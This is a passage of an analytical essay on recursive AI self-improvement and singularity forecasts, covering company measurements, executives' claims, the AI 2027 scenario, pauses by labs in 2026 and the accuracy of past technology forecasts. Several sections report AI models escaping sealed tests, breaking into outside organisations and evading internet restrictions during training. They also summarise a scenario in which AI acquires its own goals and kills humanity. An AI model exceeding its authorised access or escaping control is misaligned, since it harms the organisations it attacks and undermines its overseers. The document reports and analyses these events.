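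The physical limits Thorstad describes apply mainly to hardware. He notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so engineers cannot keep shrinking them for long. But the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence on far less power than today's AI systems use. Chalmers also thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the highest intelligence possible.

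Computing power for experiments is the scarce resource in a feedback loop that involves only software. An AI system could quickly think of many ways to train its successor, but testing them takes chips that other work also needs, and some methods that help small models do not help large ones. In a 2025 paper, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies to ask whether extra thinking can make up for scarce computing power. In one version of their model it could, which would allow a software explosion. In another, which accounted for the growing size of the most advanced models, progress required both, so a shortage of chips would limit it. With data from only four companies, they could not tell which version was right.

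Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that many small losses, rather than one large obstacle, will slow AI self-improvement. On this view, AI models become central to building new models, but adding agents and computing power to a problem also adds waste and repetition, so progress would be closer to linear than exponential. The speed example holds only if these losses stay small however many machines are added.

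### What the companies measured in 2026

Until recently nobody could observe the loop, because AI systems were not good enough to contribute much to their own development. Now they do contribute, and Tom Cunningham and eight other economists have published simple models of how AI may speed up AI research. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two of the nine, warns that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things, which has caused a lot of confusion. METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI, wants to know whether to expect capabilities to grow even faster.

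Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) applies the term "recursive self-improvement" to an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. The company, which makes the Claude models, writes that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is "not inevitable", though it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. This definition concerns autonomy, not acceleration. A fully autonomous system might improve more slowly each year, and progress could speed up while people remain in charge.

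Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged into its own software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it added that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. But it found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

These findings are compatible. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to halve the time research takes, and writing code may not be the slowest part. A rapid rise in AI's share of the work is therefore weak evidence of a runaway loop until research also speeds up.

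All of these figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads, and no outsider has reproduced them. The company has a commercial interest in showing that Claude is capable, although the finding about the pace hardly serves that interest. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, sixteen experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the experiment is still a good reason to prefer measurements to impressions.

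Standard benchmarks cannot fully replace company figures. Charles Foster of METR told Transformer, for its article *When AI starts writing itself*, that there was a big gap between one such benchmark and what AI research would require. The benchmark's tasks were self-contained and easy to check, whereas a researcher often has to decide which question to ask and may not know for months whether the answer was any good.

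Cunningham and his co-authors concluded that the feedback loops are not currently strong enough for progress to run away. The writer Ramez Naam went further in September 2026 and asked where the intelligence explosion was. He read OpenAI's own results on real research tasks as flat, even though its models had become much better at other things. These are fair objections to the claim that the explosion has begun, but they are weaker as forecasts. In the growth equation, a loop that will eventually run away looks almost the same at first as one that will not, and the value of *r* could change once AI can do all the steps of research instead of some.

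In the same month, more than twenty researchers published a joint paper on how fast AI might advance. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop deep learning, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The group reported that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. This forecast has the usual weakness of extrapolation, but anyone will be able to check it within two years. If it comes true, the speed of AI research afterwards will be the first direct test of Good's fourth step.

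## Claims of inevitable AI progress in 2025 and 2026

The heads of several AI companies announced that the singularity had begun or was close while researchers were still trying to measure whether AI was speeding up AI research. Other forecasters published scenarios with dates and numbers, and readers can already check some of these against events. Later in 2026, some of the same companies halted part of their work after their systems had broken out of tests. If AI progress were inevitable, halting it in this way should not have been possible.

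### What the executives said

In January 2026, as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round, its head, Elon Musk, said on a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity". LaPresse (2026) reports that he compared it to an event horizon, a point of no return. By the end of the month, he was calling a social network for AI agents "just the very early stages of the singularity", according to Fortune (2026). In July he wrote, "We are in the Singularity." Electrek (2026) reports that in 2024 he predicted AGI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when it did not appear. *2025 in AI predictions* rates his claim that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human" by 2025 as mostly false.

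Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference in May by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity", a line he had debated with colleagues beforehand. He later told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that to him "singularity" means "the era that we're in". In a conversation reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he made the claim more cautiously, saying that people would realise it in ten years.

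In July, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that we are in the singularity and that he had been waiting for it his whole life. *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) quotes him as expecting it to be "hugely positive". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, asked the analyst Brian Jackson whether this was evidence for Altman's claim. Jackson thought an escape was only part of a singularity, which would also require the AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. These models were working on a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

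In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term. That is slightly unfair to Hassabis and Musk, but their definitions do not help much. If the singularity is the era we are in, it has come by definition, and it is hard to see how we could still be in its foothills. If Musk's comparison holds, he has no way of knowing that he has crossed the event horizon. Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, remarks that someone falling into a black hole glides over the horizon while everything seems the same as before.

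Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) uses yet another definition, the moment when machines begin to speed up their own evolution. The answer changes with the meaning:

| Meaning of "singularity" | Had it happened by autumn 2026? |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up its own development (Axios) | Partly, but people still choose the goals and check the results |
| Machines far surpass everyone at all intellectual work (Good) | No |
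| Technology grows beyond human control | No, since companies can still switch their systems off |
| People merge with machines (Kurzweil) | No |
| Nobody can foresee what comes next (Vinge) | Doubtful, and hard to check |
| AI gradually transforms life while people remain in charge (Altman) | Arguably, but it is unclear what would count against it |
| The present era (Hassabis) | Yes, by definition |

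Marcus tests the claim against several of these definitions and rejects it each time. For Good's definition, he uses ten tasks from a bet he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and by his count current AI can do no more than two. He also points out that some employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have quietly hired people again. This is good evidence that AI cannot yet do everything people do, but it does not show how long that will last. Marcus accepts that superintelligence may come, though most likely not this decade.

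The executives have an obvious commercial interest in sounding excited. Jensen Huang has a similar interest, because his company, Nvidia, sells them their chips and profits from the same excitement, but he dismissed the talk of a singularity as "made up". The executives' interest is a reason to ask for evidence, and they offered little on anything beyond the table's first row.

Some commentators took the announcements as a sign that the singularity was approaching. An opinion piece in Fair Observer illustrates AI's future with the fable of the chessboard, in which a king owes one grain of wheat for the first square, two for the second, four for the third and so on. The fable better supports critics of such forecasts, because the doubling has to stop before the board is full. By about the 55th of the 64 squares, the king owes more wheat than the world now harvests in a year.

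### Two camps and three questions

Marcus and the executives could argue about such definitions indefinitely. Fisher and Severini think this is typical of debates about AI's future, which they say depend more on people's beliefs about history and technological change than on the technology. They call those who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents sceptics, and they divide each group by how much certainty its members claim.

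Strong transformationalists hold that the transformation is inevitable. Fisher and Severini place Vinge and Kurzweil in this group, along with Altman, who wrote in 2021 of an "unstoppable" future, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. Suleyman sometimes explains technological growth by demand, falling costs and the incentives of inventors and companies. At other times he writes as though technology had a logic of its own. Critics can check the first explanation, because demand can fall and governments can change incentives, but the second only restates the claim that the transformation is inevitable. Weak transformationalists such as Bostrom think the transformation is likely but not guaranteed.

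Weak sceptics accept long-range forecasting but expect slower growth, as Modis does with his S-curves. Strong sceptics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology so far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

Fisher and Severini say the camps divide on three questions, none of which science can settle:

1. Can something that is not alive be intelligent, and could we tell if it were?
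2. Over what span of time is it reasonable to make technological predictions?
3. Will technological growth speed up, stay steady or stagnate?

On the first question, the philosopher John Searle argued that a computer can manipulate symbols without understanding them. A machine that took over the design of computer chips would change the economy whether or not it understood anything, so his argument matters less to a forecast than it may seem. The second question also has a partial answer, since forecasters can compare how accurate short-term and long-term forecasts have been.

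Fisher and Severini compare the growth of bottlenecks with the growth of innovations. A bottleneck holds up progress elsewhere, as poor batteries once held up electric cars. If bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, each advance takes more time and effort, and progress stagnates. If both grow at the same rate, progress is steady. If innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier, and the result is a singularity.

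This is a useful way to sort opinions, but it cannot predict anything until someone finds a common unit for bottlenecks and innovations. The research on falling productivity that Thorstad also uses nearly provides one. Fisher and Severini cite its estimate that research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort has to grow by about 5.5 per cent a year to keep growth steady. If AI raised the growth of research effort to 20 per cent a year, and its work could replace a human researcher's everywhere, the growth rate itself would double in less than six years. Fisher and Severini go too far in calling the matter philosophical, because whether AI can do that is an empirical question.

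Scored forecasts also count against Fisher and Severini's account of the disagreement as philosophical. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, than people who expected it later. If the two groups differed only in philosophy, they should have predicted similar scores. But Epoch AI also notes that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is far off, because they doubt that benchmarks measure the right thing. That disagreement is closer to the one Fisher and Severini describe.

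Even then, the two sides can agree on a better test, as Marcus and Brundage did when they chose their ten tasks. Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates this forecast precisely enough to be proved wrong, then gives it about a 6 per cent chance of coming true. By mid-2027, one of these two forecasts will look much better than the other.

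Fisher and Severini are more persuasive about the effects of believing in inevitability. They warn that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. If a serious attempt to build AGI costs $200 billion and success would be worth $2 trillion, the attempt makes sense only to investors who put the chance of success above 10 per cent. A speech that raises their estimate from 5 to 15 per cent would give them reason to fund the attempt, and their funding would make success more likely.

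Axios reported in 2026 that a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build self-improving AI. It also reported that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had left to found another company, which plans to use its automated research system on its own AI first. Belief in AGI can drive such a race, but the race brings AGI closer only if the competitors are working on something that is possible. European princes paid alchemists for centuries without getting any gold, because the method could not work.

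### AI 2027 and its grades

The best-known detailed forecast of the period is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a small research group called the AI Futures Project. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In the scenario, a fictional American company comes close to automating all its programming in early 2027, and China steals its model. AI then takes over AI research, and within about a year it is far better than the best people at every intellectual task and has acquired goals of its own. After an employee leaks the warning signs to a newspaper, a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

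The story has two endings. If the committee votes to race on, robots build more robots in 2028, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. If it votes to slow down, the company spends a few months on safer methods, and people survive. The authors thought the race more likely, but in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland says they worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. Because the vote decides which ending occurs, the authors don't present either as inevitable, although in both they treat the arrival of superintelligence as hard to stop.

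Lifland also explains that the authors tried to get the large features right, such as the date and the degree of government involvement, but had to fill in particulars they knew were improbable. He recalls giving the AI's specific goals perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance. Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have made the story realistic either. For example, a startling event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each month will probably not happen in any given month, but it has about a two in three chance of happening within three years.

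In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The group later put the pace nearer 75 per cent. The table stretches the scenario's timeline from its publication date to show when its events would happen if each pace continued.

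| Pace compared with *AI 2027* | AI starts to take over AI research | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 50% | October 2028 | October 2030 |

The authors expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly. Allowing for this moved their 65 per cent dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

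The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy, which the single percentage does not show. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI has since reported that the test rejects correct answers to many of its hardest problems, so the scores may understate the models' abilities. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The scenario also predicted that the leading company would have $55 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic had already passed $65 billion by July.

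The grade also depends on the averaging method. The authors first averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power, so that computing power, the subject of seven of the fifteen predictions, would not dominate. Counting each prediction separately would have given 75 per cent. For the length of programming task that AI could complete, progress was at 104 per cent of the pace in their forecasting model but only 66 per cent of the pace in a graph they had published, which contained an error.

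One of the worst grades was for how much AI speeds up AI research, the quantity that matters most for an intelligence explosion. A comment from the *AI 2027* side on the blog Second Thoughts says this was mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. That is a fair explanation, but it means they had misjudged the starting point of the process they were forecasting.

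Their dates also moved. When work on the scenario began in 2024, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027, and it had moved somewhat later by publication. In early 2026 his median for the full automation of programming was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland expected the same automation in the early 2030s and superintelligence about two years after that. Kokotajlo therefore placed the decisive change about three years away in both 2024 and 2026. The later rise from 65 to 75 per cent was a move in the opposite direction, and two years is too short to show whether his date will keep moving later.

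Kokotajlo has an unusually good earlier record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits his 2021 essay about the next five years of AI with getting nearly everything right, apart from some dates and a predicted wave of AI propaganda that did not come. But this was a single essay, singled out after it had succeeded. The public grading of *AI 2027* is better evidence, because he and his coauthors committed to numbers in advance and published their misses. Kurzweil graded his own forecasts far more leniently. Even so, Kokotajlo and his coauthors expect that by the end of 2026 it will still be hard to tell whether the takeover of AI research is about to begin.

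### Slow adoption and public resistance

"AI as Normal Technology", the main rival to *AI 2027*, appeared in the same month. In it, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but took decades and stayed under human control. They distinguished between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting those products adopted, and argued that people and institutions limit the speed of the later stages. For example, factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly rejected technological determinism.

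Scott Alexander and members of the *AI 2027* team replied that AI could speed up AI research without first spreading through the economy. An AI company can use its new model the day it is ready, without having to persuade a hospital or a court to adopt it. This reply is strong for programming but weaker for *AI 2027*'s later chapters, in which robots build an industrial economy within a couple of years, because factories need sites, materials and power. Axios similarly argues that daily life could take far longer to change than the laboratories do. The rapid growth in AI companies' revenue is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, though a firm can buy AI long before it reorganises itself around it.

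In a joint article in November 2025, the two sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a system that could do nearly everything people can do, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They still disagreed about whether it would arrive soon and how much warning there would be.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that AI scenarios leave out how societies respond. His main targets are two accounts of "gradual disempowerment", by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in which people lose influence as AI takes over work, culture and government. He complains that the public in these scenarios hardly resists. He thinks *AI 2027* may be closer to reality in showing the United States and China as rivals in developing AI.

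Jedlička lists mechanisms that could redirect AI's course. People act on what they believe about a technology, much as in Popper's Oedipus effect. They also organise, as the Luddites did against power looms in 1811 and Hollywood's writers did against AI in 2023. Early decisions are hard to reverse, as with the 1846 British law that set the width of railway tracks. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the expectation of a technological singularity. The social singularity could come before the technological one and could prevent it.

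Public opinion has moved in the way he describes. Fortune (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton had no meaningful public backlash to build on when he left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI, and it places the turning point at about February 2026. The Luddites are a less encouraging precedent for AI's opponents, however, because soldiers suppressed them and the looms stayed in use.

Kulveit and his colleagues answer the charge of passivity by arguing that governments have usually needed soldiers and police who might refuse to fire on a crowd, but security forces that rely on AI could suppress a revolt without them. *AI 2027* also includes human actions such as a leak, a theft and a vote. Jedlička's theory is compatible with almost any outcome, since he holds that a social upheaval may stop AI, fail to stop it, or strengthen those already in power. He admits that he offers no complete predictive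 model. He gives good reasons to consider a wider range of possible futures, but he does not show which of them has become more likely.

### Pauses in a race

The pauses of 2026 are a more direct test of the claim that AI progress is inevitable. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 12 September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Altman agreed, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

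On 20 September one of OpenAI's agents got round restrictions on its internet access during training, and the company said it would pause all other tool-based training and use of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. A few days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

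These AI companies paused, at least for a while, without any agreement that their rivals would do the same, whereas Fisher and Severini, following Vinge, describe competitors who will "stop at nothing". This may be partly because competition does not always reward speed. A company whose models break into other firms' computers risks lawsuits and lost customers. The pauses also came earlier than the one in *AI 2027*, where the officials do not vote until AI has nearly taken over research.

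But the pauses were short, and a developer loses little ground in a short pause. Several groups estimated in 2026 that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, a rival that kept working through a two-week pause would increase the length of task its AI can complete by about 8 per cent. Over a six-month pause, the length would grow by a factor of 2.8. Lifland says that he and his *AI 2027* co-authors tried for some time to write an ending with a longer slowdown but could not make the politics seem realistic. Events in 2026 have not shown them to be wrong.

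Meanwhile, AI companies kept releasing models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest training run. Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced its own while OpenAI's second pause was still in the news. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, even though Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, and President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In February, Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

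This behaviour fits a conditional claim better than a claim of inevitability. Companies will slow down when their own systems frighten them and the delay does them little harm, but a long delay would require their rivals to stop as well. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. No government has yet limited the pace of AI development for every company at once, the way Parliament limited factory hours in Marx's day.

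## The record of long-range technology forecasts and the weight of a historical parallel

Nobody can yet grade forecasts for 2029 or 2045, but researchers have graded thousands of older forecasts about politics and technology. Confident experts who relied on their own judgement did poorly, while forecasts of technology prices were fairly accurate over a decade or two. There is too little evidence to say much about longer periods. Critics who compare singularity forecasts with failed theories of history also need this record, because how much a resemblance to a failed forecast counts against a new one depends on how often forecasts of that kind fail.

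### Expert judgement in politics

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began the largest study of expert forecasting. He asked economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists questions such as whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that some 280 experts (284, according to the Long Now Foundation, 2007) made about 28,000 predictions. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than all of them.

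Political views and qualifications made little difference to accuracy, but style of thinking did. Tetlock's "hedgehogs" applied one big idea everywhere and often declared an outcome certain or impossible, while his "foxes" drew on many ideas and were less sure of themselves. Foxes did better than chance and hedgehogs did worse than chance. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the best foxes' predictions explained 20 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with less than 7 per cent for the worst hedgehogs. Hedgehogs were less accurate in their own fields than outside them. Forecasters who derive the future from one law of acceleration are thinking like hedgehogs, as are critics who use one rule to reject every such forecast.

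Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, reject two conclusions that some reviewers drew from Tetlock's original study: that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, and that nobody can see more than five years ahead. The original study had not tested the second claim, because nearly all the forecasts it scored were for shorter periods. The 2023 paper therefore scored two small sets of forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997, that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also judged which borders would change.

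The table gives their average Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. The last column gives the score of an imaginary forecaster who knew how often changes would happen but not where, and so gave every case the same probability.

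| Question | Specialists | Other forecasters | Same probability for every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

Specialist knowledge improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Errors also grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2016) reports that in pairs of countries where only one had gone nuclear within 25 years, specialists gave that country the higher probability 97 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for generalists.

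Most of the nuclear questions may have been easy. As Tetlock and colleagues remark, it did not take exceptional insight to see that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build a bomb. But the result refutes the claim that all 25-year forecasts are worthless. The specialists succeeded where the causes were already visible, since Pakistan and North Korea had weapons programmes when the forecasts began. Forecasters of a singularity have fewer such signs, and they cannot study an earlier singularity to learn which signs matter.

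### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges with scientific and industrial experience rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had come true to "What were they thinking?" A forecast passed if its average rating was at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized".

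Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that about 45 per cent of the forecasts passed. The judges gave their highest ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers, and their lowest to those of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap missile defence.

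Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were correct, but in every other field fewer than half were. Computing costs had been falling steadily for a long time, whereas hibernation depended on biological discoveries that nobody has yet made. This pattern is mildly encouraging for forecasts of AI, which is a computing technology, and discouraging for the medical and nanotechnological parts of Kurzweil's programme.

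Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind their list, and Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive. He points to a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they offered even odds, give or take a factor of five. That corresponds to probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent, so anything on the main list should have been above 83 per cent. Kahn and Wiener denied that their book was an attempt to predict, but calling the innovations on the main list "very likely" is hard to read as anything else.

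Earlier forecasters had a similar success rate. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) checked predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Experts in the relevant field did no better than other people. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, so assuming that nothing will change is no safer. Predictions about the effects of technologies were less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves. Singularity forecasts are largely about effects, since they are predictions that human affairs will not continue as before.

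None of these percentages is a general success rate for long forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser tried to measure the accuracy of forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that he could learn little from past exercises. Many of the forecasts were too vague to grade. One from 1964 predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is easy to check. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was slightly too high.

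Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their calibration hard to judge. Someone whose predictions came true half the time was well calibrated if they had claimed 50 per cent confidence, but badly overconfident if they had claimed 90. Most studies also didn't compare the forecasts with a simple rule or a poll from the same time, which would have shown how difficult the predictions were. A forecaster can get a perfect score by predicting only things that are almost certain. In many cases nobody had planned to check the results, so forecasters had little reason to care about accuracy.

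Muehlhauser also faced missing data, study designs that could not show which methods had helped, and doubts about whether success with one kind of question carries over to another. He complained that people who think long-range forecasting is possible cite a few forecasts that look prescient, while those who think it is impossible cite a few that failed badly.

Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project avoided most of these problems, but few of its questions looked more than a year ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a version of Muehlhauser's review with fuller notes, gives unpublished results from the project. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants did no better than chance. "Superforecasters", the small group with the best records, did much better than chance and were roughly as accurate at 375 days as at 125. This suggests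 that their accuracy may decline slowly at longer ranges, but nobody has tested them on questions like these over 25 years.

### Dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for the arrival of human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, usually the middle of any range. Experts' dates often differed by fifty years, so many of the dates must be badly wrong.

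Many of the predicted dates for human-level AI fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, including those of 21 of the 62 experts and 13 of the 33 non-experts. One cynical explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the work seem important but too distant to embarrass anyone during their career. Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster only weak evidence that people chose dates this way. They were more troubled that experts and non-experts gave such similar answers. People's judgement improves when they soon learn whether they were right, but the experts had no such feedback because human-level AI had never arrived.

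Fifteen of the predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database had already failed, and their dates were spread in much the same way as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that newer predictions might well contain the same errors. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the database could not include any prediction that had come true, because human-level AI had not arrived. If it arrives in the 2030s, the people who said in 2012 that it was about twenty years away will have been right, even though their predictions looked just like the failed ones.

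Critics also suspect that forecasters expect great breakthroughs just in time to benefit from them. Kevin Kelly called this the Maes–Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Twelve of the predicted dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it, about 18 per cent would have fallen in that range, so the forecasters showed hardly any tendency to date breakthroughs to the end of their lives.

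AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes a second test. If people placed AI near the end of their lives, younger forecasters would expect a much longer wait than older ones. But the correlation between age and the predicted wait was practically zero (−0.017).

The suspicion may still hold for technologies that could save the forecaster's own life. Maes reportedly found that people's predicted dates for uploading human minds to computers matched the years in which they would turn seventy. But she did not keep the data, so nobody can check her result. Kurzweil expects that from 2029, when he would be 81, medicine will add more than a year to life expectancy each year. His forecast fits the pattern, but a single well-known case cannot establish it.

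### Prices that followed their trends

Forecasts of technology prices have a better record than forecasts of events. Researchers test price forecasts by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from the data available at a past date and comparing it with what happened. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used hindcasting to test six proposed laws of progress on 62 technologies.

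*Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes the finding that, among the laws compared, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. Under the general form of Moore's law, the cost falls by a constant percentage each year.

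The two laws usually agree because the output of a growing industry tends to rise exponentially. If cost falls 20 per cent with each doubling of total production, and that total doubles every four years, then cost falls 20 per cent every four years, as Moore's law would also predict. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the errors of the two laws nearly always had the same direction and a similar size. If production stopped growing, Moore's law would still predict that costs fall at the same rate, whereas Wright's law would predict a slower fall. Wright's law therefore makes the trend conditional on growth in production, and Popper asked forecasters to specify such conditions.

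Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They assumed that a technology's cost changes each year by its usual percentage plus a random surprise, and that the surprises add up. Let *m* be the number of past yearly changes the forecaster uses and *τ* the number of years ahead. The average squared error, in units of the technology's typical yearly surprise, is then

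(*m* − 1) / (*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*² / *m*)

The *τ* in the second bracket comes from the surprises still to happen. The *τ*²/*m* comes from misjudging the trend itself, because a slightly wrong slope leads further astray each year. The fraction in front allows for uncertainty about how large the surprises usually are. Taking the square root gives the typical error:

| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 past changes | Typical error with 30 past changes |
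|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 6.0 |

When forecasts are based on thirty past changes, a twenty-year forecast is typically nearly six times as far off as a one-year forecast, on a logarithmic scale. The resulting error in a predicted date depends on the speed of the trend. In Farmer and Lafond's data, transistor costs fell by about 39 per cent a year, though the change varied widely from year to year. Their formula implies that a twenty-year forecast of the cost would typically be wrong by a factor of about four. Transistors become four times cheaper in roughly three years at that speed, so the predicted date for reaching a given price would be off by only about that long. Electric cookers became only about 2 per cent cheaper each year. A twenty-year forecast of their price would typically be off by about 27 per cent, which corresponds to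 an error of some twelve years in the date.

This helps to explain why people could forecast cheap computing so well. Farmer and Lafond also forecast the price of solar panels, which had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980. They gave panels only about a 5 per cent chance of costing as much in 2030 as in 2013, when the price was 82 cents a watt. At 10 per cent a year, the price would have fallen to about 26 cents by 2024, but Chinese factories were by then selling panels for about 10 cents a watt.

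The tests have limits. Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts no more than twenty years ahead, and kept only the 53 technologies out of 66 whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster could not have known in advance which ones those were. The thirteen they left out included nuclear power, whose electricity became more expensive. Still, they report that their basic results hardly changed when they varied the selection. Expert judgement was no more reliable, since forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for decades.

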